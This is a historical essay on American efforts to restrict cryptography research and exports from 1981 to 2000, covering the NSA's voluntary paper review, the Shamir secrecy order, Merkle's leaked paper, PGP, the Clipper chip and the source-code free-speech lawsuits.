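A computer scientist with a paper in 1982 on a faster way to break a certain type of cipher would first have needed to know whether the NSA wanted to see it. The agency was to choose the subject areas after consulting the technical societies, and to invite authors in those areas to submit their manuscripts. A precise list of subjects would give secrets away, but a vague one would draw in authors whose work had little to do with codes. Hellman had run into the same problem when he asked which topics to avoid.

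An author who decided to take part sent one copy of her paper to the NSA and another to her journal. Academic refereeing usually takes months, so a prompt NSA review would not delay publication. This was probably the most attractive feature for authors, who would otherwise risk losing credit for a discovery to someone who published first.

The NSA reads the paper and returns it. The agency can propose changes, cuts or a delay, with as much explanation as it considers feasible. Even a short explanation could reveal sensitive information. Boak describes the same difficulty with being asked whether the NSA could break DES, the government's standard cipher. He would not answer, because "no" would reveal an upper limit on the agency's codebreaking ability and "yes" would reveal a lower limit. If the NSA asked the author to remove one page, she could infer that the page mattered, and she would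 learn more if it gave a reason.

If the author disagrees with the NSA, she can appeal to a five-person committee. The NSA's director appoints two members and the President's science adviser appoints the other three, so the agency's appointees can't outvote the rest. The author has no say in choosing any of them. The September draft required all five to hold security clearances, which would have let them consider reasons that the author could not hear.

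The appeal would be most useful to an author in Deavours's position, who is willing to withhold a paper but suspects that the NSA is being overcautious. An outside group with access to the agency's evidence could tell him whether the sacrifice was worthwhile. An author determined to publish needs an appeal less, because she can publish even if she loses.

The study group recommended the arrangement as a trial. The NSA accepted it tentatively, and in April 1982 its director wrote to the American Mathematical Society to explain the procedures. Pierce points out that the study group's proposal did not bind the agency. An author's right to refuse therefore depended on the law, and the government still claimed that export rules covered some cryptography papers.

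### Davida's dissent and the NSA's complaints

Davida was the only member who rejected the final proposal. He wrote a minority report against any restraints on private research. He objected, as he had at the hearing, that reviewers could not reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also worried that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that the country needed controls.

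His fear of compulsion was reasonable at the time, although the review never became compulsory. The NSA had asked for a compulsory system only months before, and the September draft had included a route to one. Pierce reports that the agency later responded to poor cooperation by threatening to enforce restrictive laws. In August 1982 the State, Commerce and Defense Departments used the threat of export sanctions to remove more than a hundred unclassified papers from a symposium on optical engineering in San Diego. Those papers were not about cryptography, but their removal would have concerned a cryptographer deciding whether to submit a manuscript.

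The NSA was not entirely satisfied either. Wallerstein reports that it worried about the precedent, presumably because a successful voluntary scheme would make compulsory review harder to justify. Davida had the opposite worry, that the scheme would make compulsory review easier to introduce.

The NSA also disliked reviewing papers at the same time as the journals, although this made the scheme attractive to authors. By the time the agency objected to a paper, the journal's editor and referees might already have read it. Even an author who agreed to cut a sensitive passage might be unable to retrieve the copies. Reviewing papers before they went to journals would have avoided this, but it would have delayed every author, including the large majority whose papers were harmless.

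The NSA worried most that a "blockbuster", a paper reporting a radical breakthrough, would be published despite the scheme and do serious damage. It expected the risk to grow as private business drew more researchers into the field. An author might not submit such a paper, or the reviewers might not recognise the danger. The agency had already failed to spot the threat in the grant application that led to RSA, although a finished paper should be easier to judge than a general proposal.

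A voluntary system is particularly weak for breakthroughs, when the NSA most needs researchers' help and they may be least willing to give it. A request for a small cut to a routine paper will often work because the researcher loses little by agreeing, but a breakthrough can make her career, so she has every reason to publish it quickly.

### Forty-six papers

By Wallerstein's 1982 count, about 46 papers had gone through the procedure. The NSA thought that two of them had implications for national security, and in both cases the parties reached a solution that satisfied everyone. He does not describe the papers or the changes, so it is hard to know whether the authors gave up anything important.

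These numbers are encouraging about how the review treated the authors who used it. The NSA raised no objection to about 96% of their papers and did not use the scheme to suppress large amounts of research, as it might have done if it shared Inman's view that doubtful cases should be decided in favour of secrecy. So few objections would also be expected if the government really was years ahead of the academics.

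The numbers are much weaker evidence of whether the scheme protected any secrets. The two objections came from the NSA, and outsiders had no way to judge whether either paper was dangerous. Nobody recorded how many authors sent a sensitive paper straight to a journal, or how many dropped a topic or quietly left out a result because they expected trouble. Such self-censorship does much of the harm that secrecy does, but it doesn't appear in the statistics. The count would have been the same if the other sensitive papers of those years had never been submitted for review.

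The sample was also too small to test the scheme against blockbusters. If one cryptography paper in 200 is a blockbuster, a random set of 46 has about a 79% chance of containing none. Two smooth years were therefore likely even if the scheme was going to fail badly on its first blockbuster.

### Two early verdicts

Wallerstein describes a scheme that was working, though the NSA still had worries. Two years later, Pierce concluded that it "has failed". He quoted James Bamford, who wrote in *The Puzzle Palace*, his 1982 book about the NSA, that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the proposal.

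Wallerstein has the better evidence on participation. He put the field's output at fewer than 100 papers a year, which implies fewer than 200 for 1981 and 1982 combined. If the 46 manuscripts belonged to that output, the NSA saw at least 23% of it. That is far from full coverage, but it is hard to say that researchers ignored the scheme. A few institutions may account for many of the 46, since MIT already sent all its cryptography results to the agency, and Wallerstein does not break the figure down by institution.

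Pierce's verdict also depends more on the early period than its date suggests. Bamford's book came out in the same year as Wallerstein's count, and Bamford may have been describing the months before the NSA explained its procedures. Pierce adds that a subcommittee of the American Association of University Professors had protested this and other government restrictions, and that one cryptographer had turned down an NSF grant for fear of NSA control. These are signs of real hostility, but they don't show how many authors were refusing to submit papers.

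Pierce was more convincing about what the NSA wanted, which was uniform review of all public cryptography research. A voluntary scheme could not guarantee that, and he thought Congress should authorise a limited system of review by law. Judged by whether it made review uniform, the scheme had failed from the start, because it had gaps that came from the same freedom that made it acceptable to researchers.

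Pierce lists three other voluntary schemes that make a more useful comparison. During the First World War, the US government asked reporters to follow its censorship rules. This largely failed because publications that were not taking part printed the information. In 1954 the Commerce Department set up an office to persuade businessmen not to send unclassified strategic data abroad, but the office also had little effect. Newspapers did generally comply during the Second World War, when the Office of Censorship issued a narrow code that identified the types of military information that might help the enemy.

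Patriotism was probably a major reason editors followed the wartime code, and it was weaker by 1981. But the code also listed fairly precisely what editors should leave out. The NSA asked for voluntary restraint but found it hard to give cryptographers a comparable list, so it had to read the papers itself and depend on authors to send them.

*Protecting Assets by Cryptography*, a Christian Science Monitor article written from the researchers' side, said that the NSA seemed to be trying to repair relations with researchers and was offering to support unclassified work, but that some still distrusted it. The agency made its first award under the new grant programme in the 1982 fiscal year, and made another jointly with the NSF. The money may have helped relations, but it also gave academics a reason to stay on good terms with the people reviewing their papers.

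The National Academies panel for which Wallerstein wrote was sceptical of secrecy in general. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) later summarised the panel's finding that policies of "security through secrecy" would chill science and eventually weaken the country's technology enough to harm its security. The panel shared Davida's concern about restrictions, although a voluntary review with few objections was a mild one.

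### A small field and an expert reviewer

Wallerstein warned that cryptography was unusual, though he left open whether other sciences could copy the scheme. The field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another. The NSA could contact nearly all of them through a handful of professional societies, and a researcher who wanted advice about submitting a paper for review probably knew somebody who had already submitted one. The field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so even with full participation the reviewers would have had about two to read each week.

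The NSA also had the technical expertise to review papers. It made and broke codes itself, so it could usually tell whether a paper affected its work, and few did. Wallerstein thought that in most other areas of science, the government would find it far harder to judge what a single paper meant for national security. Reviewers without this expertise would take longer, miss more dangerous papers and probably object to more harmless ones.

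But the NSA's expertise came from work that also gave it a stake in the outcome of a review. Its staff could recognise a threat to their codebreaking much more easily than they could estimate a paper's value to a bank or a hospital, and it was not their job to protect those interests. The science adviser's three appointees on the appeal committee were the scheme's main safeguard against this bias. They would see a case only if an author appealed, so they could not correct a general tendency by the NSA to request too many changes.

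Some of the favourable conditions were already weakening in 1982. Wallerstein's small circle of colleagues was growing as businesses took an interest in encryption, so the NSA had more papers to read and more authors had no relationship with the agency.

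## Handling papers and authors outside the scheme, 1982 to 1991

Cryptographers sent the NSA far more papers as the 1980s went on. Wallerstein had counted about 46 in 1982. Landau reported in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that the total was over 500 by January 1988. That is about 85 papers a year after 1982, nearly as many as the whole field published each year when the scheme began. Pierce's 1984 verdict that researchers were not cooperating therefore looks premature.

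The field had grown, and still nobody counted the papers that the NSA did not see. The scheme had been designed for American academics who published in journals, but in the three best-known disputes between 1987 and 1991, the authors were foreign academics, a company's employee and a self-employed programmer.

### A larger and less American field

About 100 people attended the first CRYPTO conference in 1981, according to its host, the University of California, Santa Barbara. Attendance peaked at 500 around the turn of the century. Figures for the years between are missing, so it is unclear how much of this growth came before 1991. So many other meetings sprang up that people at the 1982 conference began organising an international association to coordinate them (Kahn, 1983, *The Crypto '82 Conference, Santa Barbara*). The association later took over CRYPTO and started sister conferences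 in Europe and Asia.

The NSA was welcome at these meetings. The 1981 programme, reproduced in *Big Brother in a Quantum World*, lists an NSA official on a panel about national and commercial security, as well as speakers from West Germany, Sweden and Israel. The voluntary review had been negotiated with American professional societies, and a researcher in Sweden had little reason to send a manuscript to an American intelligence agency. By 1991 even the US government could not avoid foreign work. When its standards office proposed a digital signature standard that year, it discovered that Claus Schnorr, a German mathematician, already held American and German patents on a similar method.

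Commercial demand grew from a small base. Pierce puts American exports of cryptographic devices at $800,000 in 1978 and $1.8 million in 1979. By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used DES, the government's standard cipher, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). RSA's inventors sold their method through a company. By 1991 the buyers of the company's signature technology included Apple, AT&T, IBM, Lotus and Microsoft, according to Landau and colleagues.

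George Davida, who had dissented from the voluntary scheme, still complained in 1989 that America led the world in cryptographic research but had "no products". He was exaggerating, but ordinary computer users did have much less to choose from than banks did.

It is less clear that academics were avoiding government money. Landau reported in 1988 that some computer scientists worried about the growing share of their funding that came from the military. But no American grant paid for the work in any of the three disputes, so the government could not rely on grant terms like those it had imposed on Adleman.

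### A secrecy order against three Israelis

Adi Shamir, one of RSA's inventors, had moved to the Weizmann Institute in Israel. There he, Amos Fiat and Uriel Feige found a way for someone to prove her identity without revealing anything that an eavesdropper or a dishonest shopkeeper could reuse. By contrast, anyone who sees a card number or a password can copy it.

A simplified version with small numbers shows how it works. Everyone uses a public number that is the product of two secret primes, here 77. A cardholder's secret is 10. She squares it, divides by 77 and publishes the remainder, 23. She can then prove to a shop that she knows the secret:

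- She picks a random number, say 6, squares it and sends the shop the remainder, 36.
- The shop tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the shop asks for her random number and checks that squaring 6 gives 36.
- If it lands tails, the shop asks for her random number multiplied by her secret, which is 60. The shop checks that 60² and 36 × 23 leave the same remainder when divided by 77. Both leave 58.

An impostor can prepare for heads or tails but not both, so she has a one-in-two chance of surviving each round and about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving twenty. The shop sees either a random number or the secret disguised by a random number, and neither is any use to a thief. Working back from 23 to 10 is as hard as finding the two primes. Factoring 77 is easy, but factoring the 150-digit numbers in Landau's account was hopeless in 1987. In *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity*, Feige, Fiat and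 Shamir estimated that the scheme was about a hundred times faster than RSA-based identification methods, which made it practical for a card with a small chip.

They applied for an American patent on 9 July 1986. That summer they lectured on the work at universities in Israel, Europe and the United States, then at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Berkeley and, a week later, at CRYPTO. By 20 August the Weizmann Institute was mailing a closely related paper by Fiat and Shamir to people who asked for it, some of whom had read on a computer network about the results.

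On 6 January 1987, three days before its deadline to act, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order at the request of the US Army. Shamir and his colleagues had to warn every American they had told about the work that disclosing it could mean two years in prison. They also had to report every foreigner they had told, which included most of the people they worked with because all three were Israeli. They could not compile a full list because they had given public lectures on the work the previous summer.

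Shamir had also submitted a paper to a computer science conference in New York in May. He wrote to the conference's programme committee that it was supposed to destroy its copies, and asked for advice. Committee members told colleagues, scientists at Bell Labs made telephone calls, and a *New York Times* reporter started asking questions. Several of the callers tried the NSA. Within two days the Patent Office had rescinded the order, although it took another month and a half to tell Shamir officially.

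The official reason was that the inventors were not US citizens. Defense Department spokesmen said the Army's reviewers had not known this or that the work was already public. Shamir blamed a phrase in the application about possible military uses. He was probably right, because the phrase obliged the Patent Office to show the application to all the defence agencies. Outerbridge (1987), in *Closing the Barn Door, American Style*, cited an Associated Press story in which a Patent Office lawyer said the office had sent the Defense Department about 6,000 applications the previous year. With so many applications to review, Army reviewers could easily miss what any cryptographer would have known.

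The NSA's cryptologists did know, but nobody had consulted them before the order went out. Shamir was convinced they helped get the order lifted, and he thanked them when he gave his talk on 26 May to an audience of about 300. The agency would not comment. The evidence is circumstantial, but the timing fits, and the NSA had reason to intervene. Identification schemes did not hide messages from the agency, and Landau thought it wanted to stay on good terms with researchers who were sending it their papers. She also thought the government would probably have dropped the order anyway.

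The order did nothing except frighten its targets and publicize their work. It also exposed a gap in the 1981 bargain, which was only with the NSA. Other defence agencies could still ask for secrecy orders, and the Army had made cryptographers no promises.

### Merkle's paper and Gilmore's copy

By 1989 Ralph Merkle, one of the two students whose talks Hellman had given at Cornell, was working at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and had written a paper called *A Software Encryption Function*.

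DES had been designed for special chips and ran slowly in software. Merkle wrote that the home-made ciphers in popular software packages were often 50 to 100 times faster, though some were less secure. He proposed ciphers designed for software. One of them, Khufu, splits a 64-bit block into two halves. It uses the last eight bits of one half to choose one of 256 entries in a table, mixes that entry into the other half, rotates the bits of the first half, swaps the halves and repeats. Merkle expected most users to want 16 to 32 rounds. The user's key determines the contents of the tables, so an attacker does not know them. Khufu could encrypt 4 to 8 million bits a second on a Sun workstation.

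Anyone with a computer could then have encrypted data quickly without buying special equipment. This alone might have worried the NSA. The paper also discussed how to design the tables, and the agency had restricted publication about the design of the DES tables.

Xerox showed the paper to the government because it wanted an export licence for a program. Company executives told the *New York Times* that the NSA had reviewed the paper and preferred that Xerox not publish it. An NSA spokeswoman said the agency had no record of a review. Markoff (1989) reported both accounts in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*. Both may be true, because officials who handled the licence could have made the request without going through the voluntary programme.

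It is also unclear how hard anyone pressed Xerox. John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, wrote that the NSA bought a lot from one of the company's divisions and had threatened to take its business elsewhere. His account was second-hand, and Xerox's vice president for research replied that holding the paper back was a business decision unrelated to NSA pressure. Even without a threat, Xerox had reason to avoid annoying a large customer, and it was also waiting for a licence. It therefore had more to lose than an academic under the 1981 scheme, who could refuse the NSA with few consequences, and Merkle could not publish in a journal without Xerox's permission.

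By then it was too late to recover the paper. Merkle had given it to several colleagues for comment, and Gilmore wrote that Xerox had distributed it for months without conditions before the NSA heard of it. Gilmore had passed on rumours about the new ciphers in a post of 28 June 1989, *Ralph Merkle's new cryptosystems*. A reviewer who was unhappy about the restriction gave him a copy.

On 13 July, Gilmore (1989) announced on Usenet, a network of discussion groups, that Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" was now published and available. He first offered to sell printed copies for $10. The export rules exempted published material that anyone could buy, so he reasoned that he could now send the paper to any country. Twenty-one minutes after the announcement, he posted the full text, which went to more than 8,000 sites around the world.

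Markoff reported that Gilmore could not face criminal charges, and Xerox said it would not sue him. Merkle wrote to the sites that he disagreed with what Gilmore had done, although Gilmore had said he was acting for an author who wanted the work released. The NSA's request kept the paper out of a journal for a while, but it also gave Gilmore a reason to send it around the world and made it prominent in the argument over academic freedom. Another user, Cunningham (1989), reposted the paper under the title *the recent uproar* within a week of the *Times* covering the dispute in August.

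The case counts against the view that voluntary restraint works because authors consent to it. Merkle was apparently willing to accept his employer's decision, but one reviewer and one stranger overturned it. The 1981 scheme had asked authors and publishers to cooperate but gave no role to the people who read drafts.

### A program instead of a paper

Gilmore was still forwarding his announcement in June 1991, the month that Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). PGP was a free program that encrypted files and electronic mail with RSA and a conventional cipher. Zimmermann gave it to a friend, who posted it to computer bulletin boards and Usenet, and it soon reached other countries.

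There is no sign that the NSA asked Zimmermann to hold PGP back. It would have had little leverage, since he had no grant, no employer with a government contract and no manuscript due at a journal. The closest thing to an official request was a clause in a Senate anti-terrorism bill that January, which would have expressed the view of Congress that makers of communications equipment should ensure that the government could read messages when the law authorised it. The clause never became law, but by Zimmermann's account it led him to give PGP away before anyone could forbid it, so it may have sped up the release.

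The company that held the rights to RSA objected that Zimmermann was using its patented method without a licence. It could take action against him, but it could not recall the copies of his program, and nobody knew how many there were. Customs officials later investigated him over the program's export.

Reviewing papers would not have stopped PGP, because the important idea in it was RSA, which its inventors had published in 1978. Zimmermann packaged a known method so that other people could use it. His own conventional cipher turned out to be weak, and in 1992 a new version replaced it with one designed in Switzerland. PGP contained no breakthrough, so it was not the "blockbuster" the NSA had feared, but it did much to widen the public's access to encryption.

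### When the review ended

The record does not show when researchers began sending fewer papers to the NSA or when they stopped. The last published total is Landau's, from January 1988. In August 1989 the agency's spokeswoman said that the voluntary programme was still operating and that it approved about 93% of the academic and corporate papers it received.

The evidence that the scheme ended around 1991 comes from Stanford Magazine, which reported in 2014 that the process "was used for a decade". Inman told the magazine that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had exploded. He is a good source on why the scheme began, but he had left the NSA in 1981 and was recalling the scheme's decline decades later.

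Two earlier accounts contradict that date. Landau and colleagues wrote in 1994 that the review was continuing, with few requests for changes. Their panel included an assistant to the NSA's director, who was well placed to correct any error. The National Research Council wrote in 1996 that the procedure "remains in effect", but it relied on the 1994 report and so adds little evidence.

The NSA's statements from these years don't settle the matter. In June 1992 the agency answered fourteen questions about cryptography from Abernathy, a Houston reporter, who published the answers as *The NSA Papers* (1992). The agency said that it kept up with public cryptography and had no role in limiting the strength of encryption used inside the United States. It did not mention the paper review, but Abernathy had not asked about it.

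The procedure most likely remained formally in place into the mid-1990s, though it had stopped mattering much by then. A voluntary scheme can fall out of use without anyone deciding to close it. The 1981 plan was for a trial, but neither side seems to have published an evaluation that would have forced a decision on whether to continue.

### Warning signs

A cryptographer or an NSA official could have noticed several signs of trouble at the time:

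- Many people outside the field wanted to read the research. After *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, its inventors received 7,000 requests for their technical report.
- The NSA became less open about its results. In 1982 outsiders knew how many papers it had reviewed and how many had caused concern. By 1988 it would no longer give precise figures and would say only that it had asked for changes in "a small number". An author could not tell whether the agency was becoming stricter. The 93% approval rate of 1989 was a little lower than the 96% or so of 1982, although the two figures may not measure the same thing.
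- Congress was losing confidence in the agency. A House report on the Computer Security Act of 1987 listed prepublication reviews among the methods by which the NSA had tried to control academic work. The Act made a civilian agency responsible for security standards for unclassified federal computers.
- The NSA's plans were moving away from what businesses needed. In the mid-1980s it announced that it would stop endorsing DES products after 1988 and would promote classified designs that were incompatible with them. Banks had invested heavily in DES and worried about the cost of switching.
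- Some researchers never joined. Markoff reported in 1989 that many universities and corporate laboratories cooperated, but that some mathematicians refused on principle.

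## Keeping a legal fallback: export rules, key escrow and the courts, 1991 to 2000

As voluntary review lost influence over which papers were published, officials relied more on their power to license products. An author could ignore the NSA's advice, but a company that shipped an encryption program abroad without a licence could face prosecution. Many companies wanted to sell one version of a program everywhere, so export limits also affected what Americans could buy.

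### Software on the munitions list

The State Department's munitions list included cryptographic software alongside tanks, body armour and radar. The list covered any program with the "capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). The Commerce Department handled programs that only verified who had sent a message or that nobody had altered it, and usually granted them a licence.

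A mass-market program that encrypted messages could also move to the Commerce Department's list, but only if its encryption was weak. The National Academies describe the standard case as a program that used the commercial cipher RC2 or RC4 with a 40-bit key. Most products with longer keys stayed on the munitions list.

A small increase in key length greatly increases the time an attacker needs to try every key. The table shows this time at two search speeds. On average, an attacker would find the right key in half that time.

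| Key length | Number of keys | At a million keys a second | At a billion keys a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits (easy to export) | 1.1 trillion | 13 days | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits (DES) | 72 quadrillion | 2,280 years | 2.3 years |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 585,000 years | 585 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 billion years | 38 million years |

An intelligence agency with one of the faster machines could recover about 57,000 40-bit keys a year, but on average less than one 56-bit key. A government determined to read one bank's messages could build more machines and attack DES, but it could not read foreign traffic in bulk that way. This is probably why the difference between 40 and 56 bits mattered so much to the NSA.

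Philip Zimmermann had released PGP without a licence. He was the target of a criminal investigation for publishing encryption software on the internet, according to a footnote in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit appeals court ruling on the export rules. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, so no court decided whether he had exported anything. The footnote also mentions a man the State Department found in violation for posting an encryption program, and a law professor, Peter Junger, who said he had censored his own work for fear of breaking the rules.

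### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that encrypted calls with DES, the first such product with a major corporation's marketing behind it. Officials worried about a mass market in telephones that the police could not tap. On 16 April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, a chip called Clipper. It used an 80-bit cipher named Skipjack, which the NSA had designed and kept classified. In exchange for the stronger cipher, the government would keep a spare copy of every chip's key, an arrangement known as key escrow. It worked as follows:

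1. At the factory, engineers gave each chip a serial number and its own 80-bit key, and split a copy of the key into two parts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the renamed government standards office, was to hold one part. The Treasury Department's Automated Systems Division was to hold the other.
2. When two people made a secure call, their telephones agreed on a fresh key for that call, and the chips used it to encrypt the conversation.
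3. Each chip also sent a short block of data containing its serial number and the key for the call, which it had encrypted with its own key. Another key, common to all the chips, disguised the whole block.
4. Police with legal authority to tap the line used the common key to read the serial number. They then asked both offices for their parts, combined them to get the chip's key, and used it to unlock the key for the call.

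The government split each key into two parts and gave one to each office. One part was a random string, and the other recorded where the key differed from it. For example, if a four-bit key is 1011 and the random part is 0110, the other part is 1101, with a 1 wherever the first two differ. Either part alone is consistent with every possible key, so a corrupt official in one office would have learned nothing about the key from it. If the government had instead cut each key in half, an official with one half would have had only 40 bits left to guess, as with an export cipher.

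The White House described Clipper as "a voluntary program" (quoted by Landau and colleagues). No law required anyone to buy the chip or banned other kinds of encryption. The standard that NIST adopted in February 1994 merely allowed companies and federal agencies to specify Clipper instead of DES when they bought telephones.

But the government did use its purchasing power and the export rules to promote escrow. AT&T put Clipper into its telephone. In September 1995, NIST held a workshop on draft rules that would make it easier to export software with keys of up to 64 bits, if an authorised third party could get the keys. A 64-bit key has about 17 million times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. Foreign customers who wanted an easily exported American product would have had to choose between a 40-bit key, which was easy to guess, and a longer key that a third party could hand over.

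Nearly all the written comments NIST received opposed the standard, and few private customers bought the chip, with good reason. Only the government and its chosen reviewers could examine the classified cipher for flaws, and foreign companies had little incentive to buy a telephone when the US government held a copy of its keys. American critics also saw the plan as a large step towards a surveillance state.

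Clipper was also unlikely to catch careful criminals as long as it was voluntary, because they could buy something else. Buyers could therefore reasonably suspect that the government would eventually ban the alternatives. The government could still create some demand through its own purchases. The National Academies report that a 1995 order for 750,000 encryption products for the military's messaging system specified cards that used Clipper's cipher. The order did little to make the cards attractive to other buyers.

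### Three lawsuits over source code

The Justice Department had advised in 1978 that the existing rules for licensing private cryptographers' ideas were unconstitutional, but the courts had not settled the question when three Americans sued in the 1990s. All three wanted to distribute source code, the form of a program that people write and read. A program called a compiler must translate source code into object code, a string of ones and zeros, before a computer can run it.

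Phil Karn, a network engineer, asked the State Department in February 1994 whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints source code for several ciphers. The department replied within three weeks that it had no jurisdiction over the book. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department ruled that the disk was a munition. According to documents collected by the EFF, a digital rights group, it reasoned that each program on the disk had its own file and was easy to compile. Karn (2000) objected in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that foreigners could type in the code from the book.

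Judge Charles Richey ruled against Karn in March 1996. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the code. But he found that the government was restricting the disk because it could help foreign targets hide their messages, not because the government disliked any idea on it. The government therefore only had to show that the restriction served an important interest and was no broader than necessary. Richey also refused to consider Karn's evidence that the same ciphers were widely available abroad, because he thought the President should make that foreign policy judgement.

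Richey added that foreign intelligence services would have more cryptographic products if the government lifted its controls. This was true but a weak argument for restricting a disk whose contents anyone could type in from an exportable book. He did not decide whether the licensing scheme as a whole was a prior restraint, because he found that Karn had no standing to challenge the rules on technical data.

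Karn appealed, and the rules changed while his appeal was pending. In January 1997 the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the trial court in an unpublished order that lawyers could not cite as precedent (*Karn v. US Department of State*, 1997). Richey's opinion was a trial court ruling, so it never bound other judges.

Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he noticed that the export rules restricted encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn a message into a short string from which nobody can practically recover the original. He thought the distinction was absurd and wrote a program called Snuffle to show how to build a cipher around a hash function. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export his paper, his source code and even his instructions in English. The department dropped its claim over the paper in June 1995, four months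 after he sued.

In April 1996, Judge Marilyn Patel held that source code was speech. No court had done so before, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In December she held that the munitions rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, and in August 1997 she held the same of the Commerce Department rules that had replaced them. She suspended her order while the government appealed.

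In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed with her, two to one. The majority compared source code to a mathematician's equations, because cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely and to let colleagues test them. The government argued that code was different because it could control a computer, but the majority answered that source code could not do this until someone compiled it. They added that if speech lost all protection whenever it had a practical function, people might lose their freedom of speech once computers could obey spoken commands.

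The majority then examined the licensing procedure. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with "national security and foreign policy interests", a standard that hardly limited them. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant could appeal within the department but could not ask a court to review the final decision. Earlier Supreme Court rulings required a short, fixed time limit and prompt judicial review, and the export rules provided neither. A restraint might still have been justified if publishing Snuffle would cause immediate and direct harm, but the government did not argue that it would.

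Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, pointed out that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it, not discuss it, and thought that exporting it was more like conduct than speech. He thought Bernstein might deserve protection for his own work, but that this did not justify striking down the rules for everyone. Nelson was probably right about most users, but the majority had a strong example in Snuffle, which filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything because Bernstein had left out the hash function.

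The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it expressed no opinion on object code. That gap matters for any attempt to license AI models, because their parameters, like object code, aren't text that people can read.

The government asked for a rehearing, and on 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's narrow ruling so that a larger group of judges could hear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to Patel. At a hearing in October 2002, a Justice Department lawyer said the government would not enforce several parts of the new rules. Patel dismissed the case in 2003 and told Bernstein that he could return if there was a "concrete threat of enforcement", according to Bernstein's press release, *Crypto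 Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003).

Peter Junger wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook, but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained controlled code. A trial judge ruled that encryption code was too functional to count as protected speech. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* on 4 April 2000, comparing source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

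The Sixth Circuit accepted that national security could outweigh the right to publish code. But it said the government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rules would reduce it, which was much more than Richey had required. The court did not decide whether licensing was a prior restraint, and it sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new rules.

Karn wrote in June 2000 that two appeals courts had held source code to be protected speech, but one of them had already withdrawn its opinion. The Sixth Circuit's ruling still bound federal trial courts in Ohio and three other states, but no appeals court ruling still in force barred the government from requiring licences for encryption code.

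### The 1996 study and the new rules

Congress had also asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, for an outside opinion. In May 1996 a committee of the council reported that widespread private use of cryptography was inevitable in the long run and that its advantages outweighed its disadvantages. It found that export controls were making strong products harder to get within the United States and might encourage foreign competitors.

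Thirteen of the sixteen members had security clearances and could see secret evidence. They concluded that people could debate cryptography policy reasonably without classified information, which mattered for particular operations but was not needed to understand the policy in general. By contrast, the academics who designed the voluntary review in 1980 had accepted on faith that publication could endanger security.

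The committee still wanted to keep some controls. Its main proposals were:

- No law should bar Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption.
- Companies should be able to export 56-bit DES products easily, provided they gave the government full technical specifications.
- Approved foreign customers should be able to buy stronger products if they agreed to provide decrypted information in response to a lawful request.
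- The licensing process should be faster and clearer.

The NRC also opposed promoting key escrow aggressively, although Tech Monitor reported that it would accept pilot projects. To help the police adjust, it suggested more research funding and penalties for using encryption in a crime, according to Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (1996).

In late 1996, President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. Companies could temporarily export 56-bit products if they committed to developing key-recovery systems. This gave them the key length the committee had recommended, but with a condition that favoured escrow.

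The new rules gave people like Karn and Bernstein hardly any more freedom. Printed source code was exempt, although the government reserved the right to restrict pages that a machine could easily scan. Posting code on the internet counted as an export unless the author took precautions to keep it from foreigners. Other software could qualify for exceptions if it was already public or available from foreign suppliers, but encryption software could not.

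The government relaxed its export rules much further in January 2000. It exempted publicly available source code from licensing and let companies sell most encryption products, whatever their key length, to private customers abroad after a technical review. Karn dropped his case because, he said, "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted". The technology news site LWN reported in 2003 that Bernstein had continued his, partly because researchers still had to send encryption items to the government.

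### Why the controls weakened

The lawsuits probably influenced the timing of both rule changes. The 1996 transfer came after Patel had held that source code was speech and shortly before she struck down the munitions rules. The 2000 exemption came while the Ninth Circuit was preparing to rehear Bernstein's case, and it covered almost exactly the kind of code he wanted to publish. If the government expected to lose, it had good reason to change the rules first, because a final defeat could have limited its powers over other software.

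But no court forced the government to lift export controls on commercial products. None of the three plaintiffs was trying to sell a finished encryption product to businesses, and Karn got his exemption after losing the only full ruling in his case. Industry pressure better explains the looser rules on products. Companies wanted to sell to foreign banks and to use the same security in all their offices. The officials they were criticising also decided their licence applications, and some companies told the National Research Council that this gave them a reason to keep quiet.

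The availability of encryption abroad made the companies' case much stronger. PGP had used a Swiss cipher since 1992, and Karn noted that the code on his disk had been on foreign websites for years. If customers abroad could get strong encryption anyway, strict American export rules mainly cost American companies sales. The committee took this argument seriously but still saw value in controls, because slowing the spread of strong encryption would give the NSA time to adapt.

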